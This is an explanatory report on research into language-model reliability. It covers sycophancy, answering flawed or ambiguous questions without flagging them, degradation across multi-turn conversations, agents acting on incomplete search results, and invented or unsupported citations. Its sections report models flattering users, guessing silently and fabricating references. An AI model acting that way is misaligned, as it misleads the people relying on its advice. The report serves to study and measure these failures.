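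*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested whether models give more weight to claims from more credible sources. The study gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly, then added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong option. The claim came from the user, a neutral third party, or a more credible source such as an expert or a lookup tool. Users had more influence than neutral third parties but much less than credible sources, and models followed a source more often the better its stated track record. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's option more often than the user's.

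In some runs, the researchers also told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer. This made little difference to how often the models followed the user's false belief. On factual questions, therefore, much of what looks like flattery seems to come from giving a bare assertion too much weight as evidence.

A low sycophancy score can mislead. In another test, half of the suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time. Opus 5 adopted the user's 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. Opus 5 would look much better on a test that measured only deference to the user, but it also rejected nearly three-quarters of credible sources' suggestions, including many that were correct.

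Advice on personal matters may work differently. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged moral disputes and unpopular opinions when evaluating them independently and when replying to the person involved. In their replies, the models shifted towards agreement or avoided taking a stance. Their answers therefore depended on whom they were for, or at least on what kind of answer the request called for. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that factual and social sycophancy share a mechanism, so a model can pass a test of one and fail a test of the other. A recommendation to a hospital board involves both, since it depends on facts about the screening test and on whether the author will risk disappointing the reader.

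### Questions that rest on a mistake

A false premise can mislead a model even if the user has no preference about the answer. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that wrongly states that quenching and tempering, two different metal treatments, are the same, and then asks how enthalpy, a measure of energy, applies to metalworking. GPT-4 identified the mistake when asked whether the question had a problem, but when asked to answer the question, it explained enthalpy without mentioning the mistake.

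The researchers collected more than 15,000 faulty questions, mostly in science and engineering, from about 100 students. Some contained false statements, while others lacked necessary information or contradicted themselves. The researchers then tested four models on 1,000 questions that two annotators had independently judged faulty. They put each question to the models in three ways: asking for an answer, asking for an answer while inviting the model to mention any problem, and asking only whether the question had a problem. The table gives the share of questions in which the model recognised the fault.

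| Model | Asked to judge the question | Asked to answer, with a hint | Asked to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.1% | 48.6% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.0% | 40.1% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.8% | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 75.2% | 27.8% | 10.2% |

Ahn and colleagues then read 646 pairs of responses in which GPT-4 had recognised the fault only when asked to judge. In about 35% of them, the model had done the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In one question, a pile contains 543 club cards, Jake is holding 561 of them, and he returns 111. GPT-4 answered that 93 were left. In about 25% of the pairs it answered whichever part of the question made sense, and in about 12% it gave an answer that only sounded helpful.

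They attribute this to the model starting to write an answer without first deciding whether the question deserves one. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-72B on its own responses so that it would first choose between diagnosing a question and answering it. Its rate of recognising faults rose from 10.8% to 67.8%, while its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, stayed at about 34%. The model learned the habit from its own judgements, so it must already have had much of the necessary knowledge.

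The gap is probably smaller than it looks in the table. Every question in the test was faulty, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. A model also failed if it substantively answered a corrected version of the question, even though many users would find that helpful. And all four models are old. But the newer models in ClinDet-Bench showed a similar pattern when they explained a clinical rule correctly and then applied it to a patient whose record had too little information to decide the case.

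### Whether expertise in the subject still pays

A user who knows the subject is less likely to ask a faulty question and more likely to notice when the answer goes wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked for this advantage in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its tool for programming and related work, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

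Claude rated each user's expertise in the task from the transcript, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and who corrected whom. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she specifies the reconciliation rules a program must enforce and catches the month-end case it mishandles. She has divided up the job and supplied the criteria for success, whereas a general request for "a reconciliation script" would have left both to the model.

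A session counted as a verified success if the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28 to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices still reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of these troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Most of the benefit came with a working knowledge of the subject, and deep mastery added little. Occupation mattered less. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, and others in about 26%.

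Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, but the users may still have differed in other ways. The ratings are also partly circular, because Claude judged expertise and success from the same transcript, and a session in which the user repeatedly needs correcting will tend to look both inexpert and unsuccessful. Anthropic also sells the tool, and it could not observe whether anyone later used the work. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a capable model makes the user's knowledge redundant. Knowledge may well matter more in judgement tasks, where a novice has no automatic tests for detecting mistakes.

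### Remedies and their limits

The easiest way to reduce sycophancy is to ask a question instead of making a claim. For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute wrote 40 questions on debatable topics and turned each into ten assertions with the same content, giving 440 prompts. Two models graded the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy, such as flattery and excessive agreement, on a scale from 0 to 15. Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy than "I believe", and both drew more than a plain statement.

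Dubois and colleagues then tried to reduce the sycophancy that the assertions produced. The figures below come from their statistical model. Lower values mean less sycophancy, and only the order of the values matters here.

| Treatment of the assertion | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13 |
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Tell the model to turn the assertion into a question, then answer | 0.16 |
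| Have a separate model turn it into a question first | −0.55 |

Separating the rewriting from the answering worked best, perhaps because the answering model never received the user's claim. But the topics had no clear answers, so lower scores do not show that the advice was better. The two graders, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, were also among the models tested. A question can also contain a hidden assertion. For example, "Why is this test good value?" assumes that the test is good value.

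The results of Ahn and colleagues suggest first asking the model whether a question has a fault, then asking for the answer in a separate request. Adding a hint to the original request helped much less. Someone still has to check the model's objections, because a model asked to look for a fault may report one in a sound question.

Users can also ask for the opposing case, preferably in a new conversation where the model has not yet taken a side. Parikh found that models said yes to questions such as "Should I go with Luna?" 71% of the time, averaged over both options of each decision. If a user asks about each option separately, the two yes rates add up to 142%, so the model must approve both at least 42% of the time. That is reasonable if either choice would do, but a manager who asked only about buying and received a yes would not know whether the model would also have approved of declining.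 A persuasive opposing case does not prove anything, since a fluent model can write one for almost any position. Asking for one is most useful when the user has already decided what evidence would count.

A user who withholds their own view gives the model no opinion to echo, but also loses the chance to correct the model's mistakes. In the experiment by Seo and colleagues, a correct opinion repaired more than half of the models' wrong answers. It is better to give the evidence for a view without stating the view itself. General instructions to resist the user are riskier. Shapira and colleagues found that these instructions also made models less likely to accept corrections from credible sources, and that the two effects rose and fell together.

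### What the board wanted

The hospital manager's request mentioned that the board favoured buying the screening test. The board's preference is useful for deciding how to present the memo, but it isn't evidence that the test would benefit patients. We can't tell from the experiments how much mentioning that preference changed this recommendation, because none of them tested purchasing memos. The manager could find out by sending the request again without the preference, and once more saying that the board opposed the purchase. If the recommendation followed the board's stated view each time, the board would learn nothing new from it.

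A better request would ask under what conditions the hospital should or should not buy the test, and would state how the board weighs earlier diagnoses against false alarms and cost. If the board has a reason for its view, such as a run of late diagnoses at the hospital, the manager should include the figures without the enthusiasm. Even then, the model would lack a figure for how common the disease is among the people the hospital would screen.

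## Information the system was not given or did not use

The hospital manager's request left out the *prevalence* of the disease, or how common it is. Suppose that the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and that the hospital screens 10,000 people. If 10% of them have the disease, the test correctly flags 900 of those 1,000 people and wrongly flags 450 of the other 9,000. A positive result is then right in 900 cases out of 1,350, or 67% of the time. If only 0.5% have the disease, the test correctly flags 45 of 50 people and wrongly flags about 498 of the other 9,950, so a positive result is right only 8% of the time. For any prevalence p,

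P(disease, given a positive result) = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p))

At a prevalence of 10%, the hospital would send one healthy person for follow-up examinations for every two sick people. At 0.5%, it would send eleven healthy people for every sick one. A board could reasonably buy the test at the higher prevalence and decline it at the lower. Medical knowledge alone is not enough to decide, because the decision depends on the prevalence among this hospital's patients.

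Sometimes nobody gave the model a fact it needed. In other cases, the fact is in the conversation but the model fails to use it, or a search returns only some of the relevant records and the model treats them as the full set. These failures can look the same in a finished memo, but they need different remedies. The model can ask the manager for a missing figure, but it shouldn't have to ask if the manager gave the figure three messages ago.

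### Why models fill gaps without saying so

A model that lacks a fact can ask for it, but many rarely do. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified roughly 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, they typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but did so on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

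Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages raised their average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but made them even less likely to ask for clarification. It also made them more likely to judge a question clear, whether or not it was. A page about the 1982 film may include an actress's name, but it can't show which film the user meant.

These figures probably overstate how much ambiguity the models recognised, because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous. The instruction to answer may also have discouraged them from asking for clarification. All ten models are old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. Still, the gap resembles the one Ahn and colleagues found with faulty questions, which models often recognised only when asked to look for a fault.

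Su and Cardie suspect that training is responsible, because people who rate answers tend to reward a direct reply. They did not test this explanation, but Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for a related one in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*. They trained models on complete problems and rewarded them only for correct answers. They then tested the models on 274 problems that lacked a necessary premise, and scored them higher for asking, answering conditionally or declining than for guessing.

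The training lowered this score from 22.8 to 8.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 29.2 to 5.3 for the larger Qwen3-14B, while Qwen3-8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 84% to 94%. If every training problem has an answer, a model gains nothing by learning to notice when one is missing, and it may learn to supply a plausible value instead, as the models in ClinDet-Bench often did.

### What a question gains and what it costs

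Asking about everything would be no better than asking about nothing. In a simplified form, a question is worth asking if

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer would change the advice, q is the chance that the user can supply it, L is the loss that better advice would avoid, and c is the cost of interrupting the user. If there is a 30% chance that the prevalence would reverse the recommendation, an 80% chance that the manager can find it, and a wrong purchase would waste £200,000, the question is worth £48,000. A few minutes of the manager's time costs far less.

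In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) built AskBench, which measures whether models ask for the facts that matter. They had a language model remove or blur important details in questions from four existing benchmarks. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain became one about "a patient" with chest pain. Another model played the user and revealed a detail only when the tested model asked for it.

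Gemini 2.5 Pro obtained all the missing details before answering in only 12.4% of cases, and GPT-4.1 in 11.8%. Gemini still answered 57% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4.1 50%, so some of the missing details must have been easy to guess or unnecessary. On the complete versions of the four benchmarks, Gemini's accuracy was between 86% and 95%, and GPT-4.1's was between 70% and 94%.

Zhao, Fang and Cheng also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to ask about missing details. It then obtained all of them in 68% of cases, up from 21%, and its accuracy rose from 33% to 62%. But on another benchmark, it answered only 62.5% of clear requests without asking anything, down from 100%. The reported shares are all multiples of one-eighth, so that test may have included very few clear requests. More surprisingly, the small model's score on complete medical exam questions rose from 65% to 94%, level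 with Gemini's. We would want to rule out overlap between the training and test questions before crediting the training method with that gain.

Deciding whether to ask is harder for agents, because a question can hold up a long task until someone answers. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks that agents could usually complete and gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. The table shows how often agents used the tool and how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, first without it and then with it. Claude Opus 4.5 has no reported result for code repair.

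| Model | Asked, tool-use tasks | Success, tool-use tasks | Asked, code repair | Success, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% → 78% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% → 72% | 12% | 69% → 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

When given all the information, every model in the table succeeded on at least 87% of the tool-use tasks. Asking for the missing information recovered much of the loss, but not all. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 points on these tasks, but Sonnet asked fewer than half as many questions. On code repair, GPT-5.2 asked readily and did better as a result, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked and gained nothing.

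Pu and colleagues then varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When they described the user as a busy executive, Sonnet asked 124 questions across 300 runs, and its average progress on the tool-use tasks rose by 16.7 points. With no description, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When they described the user as sitting beside it, waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The last 80 questions added only 2.3 points. The experiment did not weigh the user's time against these gains, so it can't show when Sonnet should have stopped asking.

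Vague wording can be worse than an obvious omission. Pu and colleagues found that a phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions. Deleting the detail entirely may have made the gap easier to notice. The hospital manager's request is more like the vague version because it reads like a complete request for a memo.

Many of the questions an AI agent asks are useless because the user can't answer them. Users can usually say what appeared in an error message, but few can describe the internal state of a cache manager. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from reports of software faults, which cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, possibly because the extra replies added irrelevant material. The researchers trained a small model to ask relevant questions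 that users could answer, and it matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions per fault instead of 5.1. However, a simulated user who had the full report answered the questions, and a real user might know more or less than the report contains.

### Asking, answering conditionally or abstaining

When a fact is missing, a model can guess, ask for it, or explain how the answer depends on it. The explanation is useful when nobody is available to reply. Tong and colleagues trained models to give one. They took solvable problems, worked out which conditions each solution depends on, and removed or altered one of those conditions. They produced 120,000 incomplete problems this way and rewarded the models according to how they responded. The rewards below are the ones they used, and the replies are invented for the hospital memo.

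| Response | Possible reply to the manager | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | How common is the disease among the people you would screen? | 1.0 |
| Answer conditionally | If at least half of positive results must be right, buy only if the prevalence is above about 5%. | 0.6 |
| Abstain | I can't make a recommendation without the prevalence. | 0.3 |
| State an assumption | Assuming a prevalence of 10%, buy the test. | −0.3 |
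| Guess silently | Buy the test. | −1.0 |

After this training, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 on the incomplete problems, compared with 8.7 after training on complete problems alone. A version trained only to say "I don't know" scored 48.7. Qwen3-14B scored 57.2, compared with 49.4 for the version trained only to abstain. Models learned to abstain early in training, while asking questions and answering conditionally increased more gradually.

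The scoring ranks responses in the same order as the training rewards, which favours this method over simple abstention. The improvement over models that learned only to answer is too large to dismiss for that reason, but the three-point lead over the abstaining version of Qwen3-8B is weak evidence that the method is better than abstention. On complete school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B trained with this method scored slightly lower than the version that learned only to answer (91.5% compared with 93.9%).

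The negative reward for a stated assumption seems too harsh for advisory work. If the board meets tomorrow and nobody can find the prevalence tonight, a memo that openly assumes 10% is easier to review than one that does so silently, because the reviewer can see that the recommendation depends on that figure and check it.

### Facts that arrive one at a time

People often supply the details of a request over several messages. Even once the model has every detail, it may answer worse than if it had received them all at once. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. A model playing the user revealed at most one piece per message to each of the 15 models tested. The tasks included writing code, querying databases, solving mathematics problems and summarising documents.

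In one problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. Without the melting, he would need three hours. Eight melt each hour, so he gains only 12 and needs five hours. If the melting is mentioned last, a model that has already answered "three hours" has to revise its answer.

According to Laban and colleagues, average performance fell from about 90% with complete instructions to 65% when models received the facts one at a time. GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6% to 72.6% on code and from 91.7% to 70.7% on mathematics. The wording of the pieces explained little of the drop, since models that received all the pieces in a single message did about 95% as well as with the original instruction. Performance fell even when an instruction was split into only two parts. The two models that generated intermediate reasoning steps did no better than the others.

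The decline was mostly in consistency. For a given instruction, the scores near the top of a model's range fell by 16% on average, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models often proposed a full solution too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on their own earlier attempts. They also gave more weight to the first and last messages than to those in between.

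GPT-4o scored 93% with complete instructions and 59% when it received the facts gradually. A final message restating all the facts raised its score to 77%, still below the 91% it scored when it received the same pieces together at the start. A user whose conversation has become muddled is therefore better off collecting the facts and putting them in a new conversation than adding a summary to the old one.

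These models date from spring 2025 or earlier. Li, Li and colleagues still found the loss in a retest, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, published in September 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points when the facts came gradually, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and Qwen3-14B 22.4. Grok had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest loss. The smaller losses of Luna and Grok suggest some progress since GPT-4o, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

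Li and colleagues also tested how much the models' own earlier replies contributed to their failures. They replaced each earlier reply in a finished conversation with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a clear right or wrong answer, this corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some answers would have changed in any rerun, so not every correction was due to the missing replies. The average gain over all tasks was only 2.7 points. DeepSeek scored 14.9 points lower without its earlier replies, and coding scores also fell, perhaps because some replies contained useful work. Deleting a model's earlier replies is therefore a poor general remedy, even though some of them clearly do harm.

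Search tools do not remove the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that performance fell with every document retrieval method it tested, and the method that did best on complete questions had the largest absolute fall. Targeted training looks more promising. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), it raised the small model Llama-3.1-8B from 44.7% to 71.7% on tasks revealed gradually, partly by teaching it to wait to answer until it had enough information. Some models handle earlier evidence well without such training. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether models still used evidence from a user's past as the state of the conversation changed. GPT-5 was nearly stable, while Claude 4.5 Haiku and several open models did less well.

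### A model alone and a model with its user

A simulated user knows the whole task and readily supplies any relevant fact, but a real patient may not realise that a symptom matters, may describe it badly, or may misunderstand the advice. Suppose a model names the right condition in 90% of cases when it has every symptom and in 20% when the most important one is missing. If patients mention that symptom only half the time and the model never asks about it, the model will be right in 55% of cases (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20%), even though it would still score 90% on complete cases.

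A proper test therefore has to compare the model alone with the model and its user together. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in a preregistered randomised study. *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026, so the models it tested are older than that. The comparison can expose failures on either side of the conversation, including a symptom the patient never mentions and sound advice the patient doesn't follow.

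*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups, although a model graded the answers. GPT-5 averaged 75.2 out of 100 on the opening questions and 59.0 on the first follow-ups, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2, so GPT-5's lead shrank from 17.0 points to 8.8. The follow-ups appear to be different questions and may be harder, so lost context may not explain the whole drop. Still, someone who judged GPT-5 by its first answer would have expected too much of the next one.

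### Part of the record taken for the whole

A search can leave out a fact without giving the model any sign that something is missing. A request to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" implies that only one reservation fits. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 16 tasks like this, each with two matching records, and varied what the search returned. An agent that acted without asking might have changed the wrong record. The table compares 36 earlier agents with three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

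| What the search returned | Earlier agents that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| The first record only | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models were much more careful, but only when the search result gave them a reason to be. When it showed a count of two, they always opened the second record and then never acted, but when it showed only the first record, they nearly always went ahead. No agent could have done better from that result without asking extra questions, because it looked the same whether one record matched or two. Telling agents to be cautious made them act less often, but by about the same amount in both situations.

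Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postal code to an existing test of online customer service. When the search returned this second customer first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and the two newest models tested did so in about a fifth. Showing agents every matching customer reduced these errors, but agents then often revealed one customer's details to the other. The best solution was a search that returned an account only after the user gave a matching street address. This prevented both problems as long as users knew their address and gave it truthfully. With this search, agents completed 66.5% of tasks, about as many as when there was only one matching customer.

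Such searches also occur outside laboratory tests. In a sample of lookup tools that agents use, about two in five of those that limited their results did not indicate that more records existed. Most returned at least ten records, so a clash between two customers would usually be visible, but a longer list could still be cut off without warning.

A complete document can also lack the information needed to answer a question, and models do not notice this very reliably. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) gives the example of a report that Metallica's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to a tour. In two separate runs, a model gave opposite answers about whether this was enough to work out what the band earned from the tour. When GPT-4o simply judged whether a text was sufficient, it was right 84 to 88% of the time on two sets of questions that required combining facts,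 but only about 60 to 65% of the time on several harder sets.

Jain and Garimella got better results by asking a small model five times what was missing, picking the most typical reply, and having GPT-4o check whether the text lacked that information. Accuracy rose on nine of 11 sets of questions but fell by 13 and 20 points on the other two, so the method needs testing on the kind of document it will be used for. The models in the study are also old. A hospital could still borrow the idea when it uses a model to search patient records to estimate the prevalence of a condition. The hospital could ask how many records matched, how many the model read and which patients the search left out, and check the answers against the database.

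## Invented sources and sources that do not support the claim

The hospital memo cites a clinical trial that does not exist. Suppose it also cites a real trial for a sensitivity of 90%, but the trial's report contains no such figure. The first error is a *fabricated source*, and the second is an *unsupported citation*, a real source cited for a claim it does not support. Researchers often call both hallucinations, but the fabricated source is easier to catch because anyone can search a catalogue for the trial and fail to find it. The real trial appears in the catalogue, so somebody has to read its report to discover the problem.

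### How a model writes a reference to a work that does not exist

A language model without a search tool writes references the way it writes everything else, by computing which words are likely to come next. Suppose the memo has reached the words "a randomised trial by". A surname is likely to follow, and the model picks one that often appears near the name of the disease in its training text. That surname makes some co-authors and years more probable than others. The model then writes a title using words common in the titles of such trials, followed by a journal that publishes such trials, and a volume and page numbers of the usual length. Each part fits the text before it, but the model never checks whether the whole reference matches a real work.

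The same process can produce a perfect reference. Suppose a reference has five parts, and the model has a 99% chance of getting each one right if the earlier parts are right. It will get the whole reference right 95% of the time (0.99⁵). If the chance for each part is 70%, that falls to 17%. A reference to a famous paper appears in nearly the same form in thousands of reference lists, so its first few words make the rest almost certain. For an obscure paper, many continuations remain plausible, and once the model has written a wrong name, it continues from that name.

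Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, reproduce two apparent examples from a 2025 computing education paper. One has a real paper's title but the wrong year and three authors who did not write it. The auditors found no sign that the three had ever published together, and one of the names looks like a garbled version of a well-known scholar's. The other reference attributes a nonexistent study of novice programmers' mistakes to Andrew Luxton-Reilly, one of the auditors.

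Prominent researchers receive more than their share of this false credit. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to match the author names in apparently invented references to real researchers. The researchers it found had 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable genuine references. We would expect this if models generate names according to how often they appear in the training text. Some other names also seem to be invented, since names in the apparently invented references were 22.2% less likely to match any existing researcher.

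### Why thinly covered subjects are worst

A model can be expected to invent more references on subjects that appear less often in its training text. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested this by asking ten commercial models for references in four fields and comparing the 69,557 results with three databases of publications. The share without a close match was 27% in artificial intelligence and language processing, 39% in biomedical research, 42% in climate and environmental science, and 50% in structural engineering. Structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals, so their work appears online less than AI research does. The databases may also cover those journals less completely, in which case some genuine engineering papers would have been counted as invented.

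That objection applies less to a comparison within the same fields. All ten models did 12 to 24 percentage points worse when Naser asked for "recent and influential" works than for "seminal and foundational" ones. Recent papers have had less time to appear in other papers' reference lists, and some came out after the models' training data ended. Naser also cites a study by Linardon and colleagues, in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28 to 29% of those on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

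Models may be more likely to give false answers about subjects they know slightly than about subjects they know nothing about. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about obscure artworks and little-cited research papers, and similar questions about works the researchers had made up. The models gave false answers more often when the work was real but obscure, and declined to answer more often when it was made up. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains just enough about an obscure work to make a guess seem worthwhile, especially since common ways of scoring models reward guessing. A hospital is asking about similarly obscure work when it wants evidence on one manufacturer's test in one group of patients.

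### What changes when a model can search

When a model has a search tool, software sends a query to a search engine and adds the results to the model's input. The model can then copy a title and web address from the results instead of reconstructing them. But it still has to write the sentence that the reference is supposed to support. It may have only an abstract or a few lines from the source, and it can add a plausible detail that the source does not contain.

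The main test in HalluHard measures both faults. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Each conversation has three turns, because another model, playing the user, writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers. A separate judging system then picks out individual claims from the answers, except in programming, where citations are less common. For each claim, it looks for the cited source and checks its details, then reads the source, including PDFs, to see whether it supports the claim.

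To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of the three fields that require citations and checked up to five claims per answer. The table shows their results for research questions. The last column is the share of all claims that had a sound reference but went beyond the content of the source, calculated by subtracting the share with reference errors from the share with either fault.

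| Model | Reference error | Content error | Sound reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |

Searching removed most reference errors for both models. It also halved the share of Opus 4.5's claims that cited a real source that did not support them, but that share hardly changed for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues think the difference probably comes from what the models cite. Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedic web pages much more often, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs that the models could not open. GPT-5.2 may therefore have chosen better sources but been less able to read them.

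The benefit of searching also depended on the subject. On medical guidelines, searching cut the share of faulty claims from 85.6% to 29.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 74.0% to 48.8% for GPT-5.2. On legal cases, the share fell only from 44.8% to 33.0% for Opus 4.5 and rose slightly from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2.

On the tasks that required citations, faults became more common in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. The model predicts each new answer from text that includes its earlier mistakes. Similarly, the models that received facts one at a time kept relying on their earlier attempts.

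These rates come from deliberately hard questions, so they don't imply that three-quarters of ordinary claims would fail. Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of about 1% for the GPT-5 family, even without searching, on LongFact, a benchmark about well-documented subjects. But a user who had seen only that result would have badly misjudged how the same family would handle a niche question. Both models in the table date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

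### Why unsupported citations are harder to detect

In one case, Fan and colleagues' judging system caught a claim that the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, cover time-sensitive knowledge. The claim cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA, with the correct title, authors and year, but according to that paper the reference answers should not change over time. A reader who followed the link would find a relevant paper and might well check no further.

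Checking a claim against the text of its source takes far longer than checking the source's title. To test the judging system, two postgraduate students examined just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. This took about ten hours, or roughly five minutes per claim, because they had to understand the papers first. At that rate, the hospital's reviewer, who had ten minutes for the whole memo, could check about two claims.

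The two students also agreed slightly less often on whether a source's content supports the claim (92.5%) than on whether the source exists (93.5%). When they agreed, the judging system gave the same verdict 97.0% of the time on existence but only 87.9% of the time on support. It reads at most about 1,500 words of the evidence it collects, so it can miss a supporting passage, and some of the content errors in the table are probably the system's mistakes.

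An unsupported claim can also be true. If the screening test does have a sensitivity of 90% but the memo cites the wrong trial for it, the board will have the right figure but won't know where it came from. It couldn't tell, for instance, whether the figure was measured in people without symptoms, whom the hospital wants to screen, or in people who were already ill. A test may perform quite differently in those two groups.

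### What audits of commercial models found

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then the newer model, for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of the works cited by GPT-3.5 did not exist, compared with 18% for GPT-4. These figures are historical, but the drop encouraged the hope that each new model would invent fewer references than the last.

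Naser's audit shows that this has not always happened. It scored every reference from 0 to 100 on how well it matched a database record, with 60% of the weight on the title and 20% each on the authors and the year. Its main results count a reference as invented if it scored below 80. That is too strict, because a model with web search separately judged 71 of 75 references scoring between 65 and 79 to be real. The table gives the share of unmatched references under both thresholds for six of the ten models, none of which had a search tool.

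| Model | Below 80 | Below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |

Across all ten models, 42% of references appeared invented under the stricter threshold and 17% under the looser one. GPT-5-mini did better than its predecessor, GPT-4o-mini, under both thresholds, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than its own predecessor. GPT-5-mini also gave fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini for the same requests, so it may have improved partly by leaving out less certain ones. Most of these models are small, cheap versions, so the results are weak evidence about the developers' best systems.

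Only 6% of the references below 80 resembled no indexed work, and Naser concludes that models mostly distort real papers instead of inventing new ones. That may be true, but an invented title made of standard phrases will also resemble some real title in a very large database.

When Naser asked the models about the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Naser takes this as evidence that the request causes the fabrication. But answers without citations cannot contain invented ones, and they may still be wrong. The result does suggest that asking for references as a precaution can add a new kind of error to a memo.

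In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses cited by systems that do search. They counted an address as invented if it was dead and had never been saved in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. By this measure, between 3 and 13% of the addresses from ten systems were invented.

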